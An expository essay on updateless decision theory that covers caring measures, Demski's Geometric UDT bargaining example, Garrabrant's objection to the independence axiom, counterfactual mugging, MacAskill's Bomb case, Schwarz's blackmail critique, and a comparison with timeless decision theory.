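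The formula for V(π) is compatible with this reading because it uses probability and utility only as a product. If the agent made one branch nine times as probable and divided all the utilities there by nine, every policy would keep its score. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the agent's choices whether it thinks the branch is likely or cares a lot about it. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant considers a coin with a 90% chance of landing heads and describes himself as caring nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails.

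A similar idea exists in the philosophy of physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch, which makes it hard to say what an agent is uncertain about. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2004) that such an agent should care about all its future branches, and that the probabilities in its decisions are how much it cares about each one. Her branches all exist and lie in the agent's future, whereas UDT applies the same kind of weight to branches the agent has already ruled out.

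One reader of Dai's post asked what would be wrong with wishful thinking if the weights are a matter of taste. Why not care only about the worlds where everything turns out as one would like? Dai replied that people don't have such preferences. He asked the reader to imagine a proof that all possible worlds are real. If the reader still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, Dai argued, they must already care more about some worlds than others. This explains why few people would behave this way, but it gives no grounds for criticising someone who did. The forum post *PSA* objects that a "caring measure" seems unmotivated, since what is probable shouldn't depend entirely on what anyone prefers.

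David Matolcsi accepts the arbitrariness in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He distributes only about 0.1% of his care among worlds in proportion to how simple their mathematical laws are. The rest follows other weightings, such as one that gives ½ to the most dramatic possible universe, ¼ to the next most dramatic, and so on. He still behaves fairly normally because the world he observes looks lawful and contains no dragons, so he thinks he has little influence over the most dramatic universes and little idea of how to improve them. He roughly estimates that only 1% of the influence of his decisions comes from these other kinds of worlds.

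If probabilities are degrees of caring, weighting each branch in proportion to its prior no longer guarantees much fairness. An agent that cared a million times more about heads than about tails would still be weighting the branches this way. The updateless agent is distinctive because it keeps the same weights when it learns which branch it is in.

### Puppies and rainbows

Fixed weights can have an unwelcome result when the agent is unsure about its own values. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski illustrates this in *Geometric UDT* (2025) with a superintelligent machine that must find out what people want. Its designers have narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely hypotheses: people value puppies, or they value rainbows. The machine will learn which is correct within three seconds of being switched on.

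In Demski's first version, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Anything else is worth nothing. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, and always making puppies has an expected value of 45. Making whichever one people turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95. UDT recommends that policy, so the machine acts as if it had updated on what it saw.

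In the second version, each hypothesis also assigns value to what the machine does in the world where the other is true. Someone who loves puppies wants them to exist just as much in the world where people love rainbows as in their own. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a term he credits to the forum user Diffractor.

| Policy | Utility if people value puppies | Utility if people value rainbows | Expected utility by the prior |
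|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT recommends making only rainbows. If people turn out to love puppies, the machine will learn this within three seconds and still make no puppies. The policy isn't wasteful, because making any puppies would mean making fewer rainbows. It also gives the puppy hypothesis its full weight of ½, but that doesn't change what the puppy-lovers get.

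Changing the prior doesn't help. If p is the probability of the puppy hypothesis, making only puppies is worth 180p and making only rainbows is worth 200(1 − p). Making what people value is worth 90p + 100(1 − p), which is halfway between them, so it can never be the single best policy. The machine makes only rainbows when p is below about 53% and only puppies when p is above that. At the threshold, it is indifferent among all four policies.

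The result depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. Suppose each gives the other world a fraction n of the weight it gives its own. Making only rainbows is then worth 50 × (1 + n), while making what people value is worth 95. The machine ignores the evidence only if n is above 0.9. If puppies were worth 50 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

Demski points out that people can care about a world that doesn't exist, because a single world can contain what he calls windows to other worlds. Someone might think through in detail what would have happened if people had loved rainbows, or simulate it on a computer. A person who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system of cells that switch on and off, cares about them whether or not anyone runs it. People can also care indirectly. If a being like Omega creates or destroys puppies according to what it predicts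 the machine would have done in the other world, even someone who cares only about real puppies has a stake in that world.

### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero would avoid the problem, but Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. He suggests instead treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and applying a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for dividing the gains from a bargain.

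A negotiation needs a fallback that applies if the parties can't agree. Demski uses the updateful policy, under which a hypothesis gains influence as the evidence makes it more probable. Let V_h(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true, and let π₀ be the updateful policy. His theory, Geometric UDT, picks the policy that maximises

Π [V_h(π) − V_h(π₀)]

which is the product of every hypothesis's gain over the fallback. Because the rule multiplies gains instead of adding utilities, it won't leave one hypothesis with nothing to give a large amount to another. It also doesn't matter what scale each hypothesis uses. If all the puppy utilities were twice as large, UDT would switch from making only rainbows to making only puppies, but every product of gains would simply double. In a variant of the rule, Demski gives more probable hypotheses more weight in the product.

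In the puppies-and-rainbows example, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis a score of 90 and the rainbow hypothesis a score of 100. The machine has two worlds to fill. If it fills x worlds' worth of space with puppies, the puppy hypothesis gets 90x and the rainbow hypothesis gets 100 × (2 − x). At the fallback, x = 1, and changing x in either direction raises one score only by lowering the other. No alternative is therefore better for one hypothesis without being worse for the other, so the machine keeps to the updateful policy and makes whatever people value.

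A trade becomes possible if each product is easier to make in the world where people don't want it. Suppose that filling the puppy-lovers' world with puppies is worth 40 and filling it with rainbows is worth 150, while filling the rainbow-lovers' world with puppies is worth 80 and filling it with rainbows is worth 100. As before, only puppies count under the puppy hypothesis and only rainbows count under the rainbow hypothesis, but they count in both worlds.

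| Policy | Utility if people value puppies | Utility if people value rainbows | Expected utility by the prior | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 40 | 100 | 70 | 0 and 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 250 | 125 | −40 and +150 |
| Always make puppies | 120 | 0 | 60 | +80 and −100 |
| Make what people don't value | 80 | 150 | 115 | +40 and +50 |

UDT still makes only rainbows, for an expected utility of 125. An updateful machine makes what people value, even though the swap in the last row would give more utility under both hypotheses. Geometric UDT picks the swap, which has a product of 40 × 50 = 2,000. Dividing either world between puppies and rainbows gives a smaller product.

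The swap has a lower expected utility than making only rainbows, but it is the best policy for an agent with a different prior, one that gives the puppy hypothesis a probability between about 56% and 79%. Demski explains that any policy that isn't wasteful maximises expected utility for some prior, so an agent that follows Geometric UDT still behaves like a UDT agent. He distinguishes between the "honest" prior, which represents what the designers believe, and the "fair" prior, which the bargain produces.

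### Objections to the bargain

One commenter thought that making only rainbows was the right answer. If, under both hypotheses, value doesn't depend on which world the machine is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. In the commenter's view, the answer looks wrong only because real people also want the machine to follow a good process for working out what they value. The commenter thought a well-built machine would follow that process instead of maximising an average over hypotheses.

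Demski agreed that the machine should make only rainbows if the 50–50 split is the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and the split only represents uncertainty about them, he thinks the machine should serve those values. He argued that we know Geometric UDT is better by people's true values, even though nobody knows what those values are.

That is true only in comparison with an updateful machine. In the original example, people who love rainbows get 100 from Geometric UDT and 200 from a machine that makes only rainbows. They get less under Geometric UDT because the bargain protects people who love puppies from getting nothing. Demski acknowledged in the same exchange that the usual case for having a machine learn people's values depends on the hypotheses not being nosy.

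Matolcsi first pictured his different ways of weighting worlds as members of a parliament who negotiate, but settled on adding up their weighted scores because he could find no case where the parliament did better. Puppies and rainbows is a case where the two methods lead to different policies, though people who accept the commenter's argument won't agree that negotiating does better.

Directly opposed hypotheses cause a more technical problem. Suppose the designers add two hypotheses to the version with the swap, one on which people want as much blue paint as possible and one on which they want as little as possible. The swap doesn't affect paint, so its gains are 40, 50, 0 and 0, and their product is zero, which is no better than the fallback. Changing the amount of paint wouldn't help, because the result would be worse than the fallback under one of the two new hypotheses. A single opposed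 pair is therefore enough to make Geometric UDT indifferent to a trade that is better under some hypotheses and worse under none.

It might be possible to leave such a pair out of the negotiation. But if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can help one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when a machine learns its hypotheses from data. He suggests that the policy might need to avoid waste only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen to almost certainly include actual human values.

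Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the version with the swap, a machine that made nothing would leave the puppy hypothesis 40 below the fallback and the rainbow hypothesis 100 below it, for a product of 4,000, twice that of the swap. The rule therefore has to exclude any policy that leaves a hypothesis worse off than the fallback, as Nash's rule does.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

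Demski took the name of his theory from Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality", which departs further from standard theory. The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives it from a few axioms about preferences between gambles. Garrabrant rejects one of these, the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives either A or C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

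Garrabrant's counterexample is about a married couple deciding where to live. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job he would love in California, where Alice would like living about as much as in Boston. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

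An example with invented utilities shows how multiplying produces this pattern. Bob's utilities are 1 for Atlanta, 4 for Boston and 10 for California, and Alice's are 3, 1 and 1, in the same order. The couple chooses the plan with the highest product of their two expected utilities.

| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
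| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.48 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference, which breaks the axiom.

The standard objection is that someone could exploit such a couple. Once the job falls through, they would pay to switch their plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that an updateless couple would not want to switch, because they would still count the branch in which Bob got California. They would move to Atlanta as agreed.

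*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) connects this reply to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows if people carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. Carrying out one's plans is enough to prevent the exploitation, so a couple that does so can safely break the independence axiom if it keeps considering what can no longer happen. One commenter accepted this but thought the essay had shown only that people could give up the second assumption, not that they should.

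In a 2022 comment that the essay quotes, Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". He thought the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to see that utility theory as a whole was mistaken.

UDT itself satisfies the independence axiom. Its formula is a weighted sum, so adding the same chance of the same outcome to two policies changes both scores equally and can't reverse their order. Dai, commenting on the essay, recalled that UDT had come partly from doubts about independence. In 2009 he had noticed that the axiom fails for uncertainty about which observer one is, and Nesov had pointed out that it also fails for other kinds of uncertainty. Dai kept expected utility in his first version as a placeholder for handling mathematical uncertainty,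 and as far as he knows, nobody has found the right replacement.

Defenders of the axiom can also answer the couple's case with Fallenstein's 2012 argument that if people care about how a decision comes about, the description of the outcome should include it. Moving to Atlanta after Bob has narrowly missed out on California would then be a different outcome from moving there when California was never possible, and the couple's preferences would no longer violate the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that the same argument could excuse any choice, so the axiom would forbid nothing. Describing outcomes this way also gives the couple a utility function that depends on what might have happened elsewhere, much like the nosy hypotheses in Demski's example.

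## Why keep a commitment that was never made?

When Omega asks for the $100, the agent has not promised to pay. Under UDT it pays anyway, because it would have planned to if it had thought about the game before the coin toss. Defenders of UDT give several reasons for acting on a plan that nobody made. Critics reply that none of these is a reason to pay once the agent knows the coin landed tails.

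### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares use the transparent Newcomb problem to argue from precommitment. Applied to counterfactual mugging, their argument has two premises. The first is that an agent with enough notice would bind itself to pay, since this raises its expected payoff from nothing to $4,950. The second is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to take that action without being bound. They defend the second premise by pointing out that a predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether or not a contract forces the agent to do it. Contracts also take foresight and often cost money, so an agent that can do without them is better off.

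The second premise is easier to accept in the original Newcomb's problem. An agent that acts as if it had committed to taking only the opaque box will almost certainly find $1,000,000 inside, whereas one that acts as if it had committed to paying Omega just loses $100. Defenders can answer that one should judge a way of making decisions before needing it, and that anyone choosing in advance should choose one that pays Omega. This answer works well for future encounters with Omega, but less well for someone who first considers the question after the coin has landed.

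A second argument concerns agents that can rewrite their own programs. The assumptions are that such an agent rates each possible program by the utility it now expects from running that program, and that following a sound decision theory would not lead an agent to abandon it. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take one box, provided the predictor has not examined it yet.

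However, the rewritten agent is not a full UDT agent. It still takes both boxes if the predictor examined it before the rewrite, because rewriting cannot change that prediction. And if the original agent had already seen Omega's coin land tails, it would write a program that refuses to pay. The argument therefore supports becoming updateless only about what the agent has yet to learn when it rewrites itself.

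A third argument starts from the principle that free information should never leave a rational agent worse off on average. Suppose the agent can decide whether to authorise the $100 payment before seeing how the coin landed, and Omega bases its prediction on that decision. An EDT agent authorises the payment and expects to gain $4,950. If it saw the coin first, it would refuse after tails and expect to gain nothing, so it would pay up to $4,950 to avoid seeing the coin.

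A UDT agent doesn't need the blindfold. When it can see the coin, it can still follow any policy it could have followed without seeing it, by responding to both results in the same way. Seeing the coin therefore can't make its best policy worse, as long as Omega doesn't penalise it merely for looking.

Defenders of updating can question the principle. Information often harms people because of how others respond to it. A criminal may threaten someone who witnessed a crime, for example, but that doesn't show the witness reasoned badly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments from precommitment and information get their force from a more basic one: agents who choose this way end up with more utility.

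### When an agent trusts its later self

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) worked out when an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never wants to change them.

In the model, some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they replace its responses to certain other observations. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves those responses unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Every policy π has an effective version, eff(π), which replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and builds the changes that action would have made into the policy itself.

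The theorem for UDT1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that two policies have the same expected utility if their effective versions are the same. Expected utility may depend on what an agent does, but not on whether it rewrote itself to do it. A self-modifying policy π therefore has the same expected utility as its effective version, eff(π), which contains no self-modification, so π can't be strictly better than every other policy. In counterfactual mugging, a robot that rewires itself to pay can expect $4,950, the same as a robot that simply pays.

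Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT1.1 agent chooses all its responses in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when they reach a situation. A UDT1.0 agent is more like them, because it chooses each response separately while uncertain about the others. But it may want to rewrite itself when its different selves fail to coordinate, as in the $10-or-$20 game.

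Their second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in it to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. Under this assumption, a UDT1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The researchers call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

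A third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five other assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one response and can't trigger another self-modification.
- A self-modifying action is worth as much as its twin would be if the policy already included the change.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1.0, but not necessarily which actions it will take.
- For any two observations, the agent is certain that the response it chooses to one of them is also part of the best pair of responses to both.
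- If the agent knows only that its second response will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it expects to do at least as well as it would with the best pair it could name.

Here the agent trusts its later self because it knows how that self decides, which is a very demanding assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

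In these theorems, the agent evaluates self-modification using the prior it started with. An agent that rated decision procedures by the posterior it would have at the moment of choice could similarly approve of updating. Stability is therefore a stronger argument against CDT, whose followers should change their decision procedure by CDT's own standard, than for UDT.

### The case against paying

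The agent knows that the coin landed tails, that Omega will never return and that its $100 will benefit only Omega. Paying Omega violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle William MacAskill proposes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of each action's payoff should choose the action with the highest payoff.

Critics can accept that it would have been good to commit to paying in advance, but deny that an agent who never did so has a reason to pay. A homeowner who would have been wise to buy fire insurance in January, but never thought of it, has no reason to send the insurer a premium in December after a year without a fire. A defender of UDT would reply that the insurer would have paid out only to people who had signed a contract, whereas Omega pays anyone who would have handed over the $100. The agent's disposition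 to pay therefore serves as the contract, and the agent can't keep the benefits of that disposition while refusing to act on it.

The reply explains why the disposition is valuable, but a critic can still call it a disposition to act irrationally. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes it as standard lore among decision theorists that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. Parfit's hitchhiker would be an example, because someone who irrationally keeps promises gets out of the desert alive.

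### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show as vividly as possible how following such a disposition can harm an agent. He aimed it at functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which gives the same answer as UDT in this case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

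A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

The agent's policy for what to do on seeing the bomb affects the prediction, so by the prior there are four possibilities.

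| Response to a bomb in Left | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, so Left is free | Burns to death |
| Take Right | Pays $100 | No bomb, so Left is free |

If death is as bad for the agent as losing B dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of B/10²⁴, while taking Right costs almost exactly $100. UDT therefore recommends Left unless B is more than about $10²⁶. An agent that, like the hitchhiker, valued its life at $1,000,000 would burn to death to save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

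The table assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which the original description doesn't specify. One commenter pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, UDT recommends Right. The real agent's response to a bomb would then not affect the prediction, so it could take Right without losing anything in other branches.

In a comment on the critique, Demski defended taking Left in the version where it does matter. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that agents who would take Left do better than those who would take Right. He said that objecting to the policy because of the one disastrous case is like calling a good bet irrational because it lost. If MacAskill had said only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, without mentioning a predictor, UDT would recommend Right.

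The comparison with betting is imperfect because a gambler can't withdraw a bet after losing it, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right. Demski defends taking Left on the grounds that an agent that would take Right in this situation almost always ends up paying $100. This argument justifies taking Left only to someone who already agrees that the action should be judged by the prior.

MacAskill also doubts that the prior is a sensible standard in ordinary cases. Suppose someone thinks they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and discovers the opposite. He argues that judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski replies that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever turns out to taste better, so UDT recommends hummus.

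The commenter who raised the question about the simulation thought that one version of Bomb does count against UDT for humans. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb, and an agent that cares only about itself can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, it will disappear as soon as it chooses, whichever box it takes, but if it isn't, taking Left will kill it, so it should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking at the boxes. The first commenter agreed, but said that this person had made no such commitment.

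### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. In one of his examples, a person has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and they can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and the situation will never recur. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, so it doesn't help the victim that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed.

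A commenter objected that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only a fraction f of those who would refuse. By the prior, a policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs f × $100,000, so refusing is better only if f is below 1 in 100,000. If f were even 1%, refusing would cost $1,000 on average and UDT would recommend paying. Schwarz answered that his objection still applies when the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

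Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined, so CDT agents do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes all the people who avoid blackmail because they would refuse to pay. He accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would care about avoiding blackmail. But the engineer's best choice also depends on the environment, and it would be a mistake to build an FDT agent if someone set out to punish such agents.

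Defenders usually exclude such environments as unfair, since any theory would do badly if someone punished its followers for following it. Schwarz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares have no neutral definition of a fair problem. A causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair because the agent can't control what is already in the box.

In another of his examples, Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have a child. They know that having one would make them miserable, but they would rather be miserable than not exist. They have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they might never have been born, so FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

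The CDT agent owes that life to a father who didn't follow CDT. If the father had also known that a child would make him miserable and had followed CDT, the agent would not exist. So FDT does better when we compare families that consistently follow one theory, given how much the agent values existing, but CDT does better when we compare individuals who have already been born. As in the blackmail case, the disagreement is about whom to include in the comparison.

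Schwarz proposes getting the benefits of commitment by changing what agents want instead of how they decide. For example, suppose two prisoners are exact copies, and each gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A CDT agent that cares about both sentences equally has no reason to confess. If the other prisoner is silent, confessing raises the total from two years to ten, and if the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Similarly, a proud CDT agent that would rather be ruined than give in won't pay a blackmailer.

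This solution does not extend easily to Omega. A CDT agent would pay the $100 only if it valued money in a branch that it knew had not happened. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz isn't worried because such problems almost never occur. One commenter objected that changing an agent's goals to correct its choices removes the distinction between those goals and how the agent pursues them.

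### What depends on the agent's choice

Other objections concern FDT's instruction to consider what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one doesn't seem to depend on how the prediction is made. Demski accepts that taking both boxes may be right when the predictor is this crude.

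MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines are running the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omit it whenever an ordinary one does. The two run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same algorithm in different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm may likewise depend on how someone interprets the simulation.

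A related worry is that FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point if a mere statistical cause gradually becomes more like a predictor. Demski replied that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, since a tiny change in an option's value can make it the best one.

He thinks the problem of identifying algorithms is serious, but says many of the disputed cases don't require a solution to it. If a problem specifies how the predictor responds to each policy and gives a prior for every chance event, the best policy is well defined. Counterfactual mugging and Bomb can both be specified this way. The problem returns when an agent has to work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its policy.

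### One commitment to cover every case

Critics and defenders agree that being bound can be useful, so Elias Schmied suggested in July 2026 calling the subject commitment theory. It would cover how to bind oneself to choices that will be irrational when the time comes, leaving decision theory to cover which choices are rational.

Schmied recommends making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made it will refuse blackmailers and pay the driver after being rescued from the desert, without claiming that either choice is rational in the moment. They will also take Left in Bomb. Schmied describes such a person weeping in front of the bomb and wanting to take Right, but feeling unable to betray their past self. Whether anyone could keep the commitment in that situation is a psychological question.

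This gives a good answer to anyone who hasn't met Omega yet. They don't have to foresee counterfactual mugging to be committed to paying, because the general commitment covers it. But it gives someone who first considers the matter after seeing tails no reason to pay. Anyone who has made the commitment and finds they could break it still needs a reason to keep it. Critics would say breaking it is rational, and the new name doesn't show they are wrong.

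Someone making the commitment also has to choose a point of view from which to judge what "would have been good". If they judge from the moment they make the commitment, they don't have to disregard anything they already knew. If they judge from some earlier state of ignorance, they need to say which one and why it should bind them now. Schmied doesn't consider the proposal a final answer and expects that the deeper philosophical questions can't be avoided.

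### An agent that might be the simulation

On another proposal, the agent can update on what it sees and still reach the updateless answer. Suppose that after heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating an agent that sees tails. An agent that sees tails should then give equal probability to being real and to being the simulation. Paying loses $100 if the agent is real and causes Omega to pay $10,000 if it is simulated. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 in expectation, the same as under UDT. The argument works only if a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, so it doesn't help the selfish agent in Bomb.

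The agent also has to assign the right probability to being simulated. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 75% accurate. She tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either fills the opaque box at random or simulates the agent. There is always one real choice, and half the time there is also a simulated one. Halfing keeps the probability of each coin result at ½, so the agent has a ¼ probability of being the simulation. Thirding, the rival view, applies the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to the world with two choices and raises the agent's probability of being the simulation to ⅓.

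With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent takes only the opaque box whether it accepts halfing or thirding. If the transparent box holds $400,000, the two views lead to different choices. Under the prior, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000. For a CDT agent that accepts halfing, taking one box has an advantage of ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000, so it takes both. For one that accepts thirding, the advantage is ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $67,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

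Cooper and colleagues generalise thirding to predictors that run no copy of the agent. Roughly, the more strongly something responds to the agent's policy, the more probability the agent gives to being that thing. If these responses are smooth, a CDT agent can settle on a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the policy's expected utility, calculated from the prior. It can therefore settle on worse policies as well as the best one.

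In one of their examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin who chooses twice, the best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. A CDT agent can also settle on a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and is worth about 1.68.

Bomb has more than one stable policy as well. Suppose the predictor's simulation sees a bomb and cares about the real agent. An agent that expects to take Right is equally likely to be real or simulated when it sees the bomb, so it won't risk taking Left. An agent that expects to take Left will almost never see a bomb in reality, so if it sees one, it is almost certainly the simulation. It then takes Left so that the real agent finds no bomb. A CDT agent that is unsure whether it is simulated can therefore make the updateless choice, but doesn't have to.

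Cooper and colleagues also proved that in at least one problem where the response to the policy changes abruptly, a CDT agent can't settle on the best policy under any reasonable assignment of these probabilities. By "reasonable", they mean that the assignment gives some probability to the agent being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to it being in a situation that can't arise under its policy.

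### Are acts and policies separate questions?

MacAskill thinks FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". Those theories assess acts, while FDT seems to assess ways of making decisions. He suggests using CDT to assess both, a view he calls Global CDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a proponent of this view could hold that not paying the driver is the right act, but that it is best to be the sort of person who pays.

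Global CDT still doesn't support paying Omega. Once the agent has seen tails, being disposed to pay has no good effects either, unless Omega or someone else will respond to that disposition later. An updateful judgement about dispositions has the same problem as an updateful judgement about acts.

Demski wants to convince people who see no appeal in UDT, and he rejects the idea that the two sides are merely asking different questions. He contrasts two views of what a decision theory is for. On the advice view, someone describes their beliefs and options, and the theory recommends an action. On the design view, an engineer chooses a procedure that turns beliefs and options into actions, then tests how well it does on a problem. The problem can depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, including hypothetical ones, but not on its source code.

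This test is fair only if the beliefs that the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent is put into it. Demski calls this calibration. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT. The agent is supposed to believe that smoking is evidence of having the lesion, but CDT agents smoke whether they have the lesion or not. An agent that knows it follows CDT therefore can't believe both that the statistics are correct and that they apply to agents like itself. The transparent Newcomb problem is calibrated, because the predictor can determine what any procedure would do on seeing two full boxes, fill the boxes accordingly and then let it choose.

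Demski considers a weaker and a stricter form of calibration. The weaker form allows a predictor to ask about an observation that never occurs. If we judge procedures by their average utility, UDT comes out best, and paying Omega is correct. The stricter form requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even when the predictor is only imagining the agent, so an imagined agent must know that it might be imaginary. That gives an updateful agent the information it needs to reason as in the simulation approach. Demski prefers the weaker form because it seems to allow more kinds of problem, though he might be persuaded that both allow the same ones.

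He also argues that good advice shouldn't set the parts of a single agent against each other. An agent in the real world is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, much as an animal's organs work together. When the self that sees tails keeps its $100, it costs the self that sees heads $10,000. But Demski allows that an agent might want money only in whichever world is real. Such an agent can treat the coin result as part of what determines its values, like the hypotheses about puppies and rainbows, and may then refuse to pay. He has not fully worked out this idea.

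The design view measures success by averaging over everything that might have happened. Critics can reject this measure because it already gives weight to branches the agent has ruled out. They can also reject calibration. According to Demski, the philosopher David Lewis wanted decision theory to give correct advice even to somewhat irrational people, such as those who are wrong about what they will do.

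Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback that its rivals avoid. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem does not supply. Each calibrated problem has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them. The drawback is minor for an agent whose designers have already given it a prior. For any other agent, someone has to decide what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths to assume.

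## Is updateless decision theory a limiting case of timeless decision theory?

UDT needs a prior because it ignores the agent's observations. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) uses them, yet it gives the same answers as UDT in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy and Parfit's hitchhiker. The theories disagree about counterfactual mugging, where a TDT agent refuses to pay because it knows how the coin landed. UDT therefore looks like the limit of TDT as the agent uses less and less of its information. But the theories also differ in two other ways.

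### The output of a computation as a cause

TDT uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way of using such a graph to work out what would happen if a variable had a different value. One sets the variable's node to that value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" cuts the arrow from the weather to the needle, so the needle's new position gives no reason to expect rain.

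Yudkowsky (2009) explains in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that CDT in effect performs this operation on the agent's physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state is a cause of both its act and the prediction. Cutting the arrow into the act removes the connection between the act and the prediction, so a CDT agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full whatever it does.

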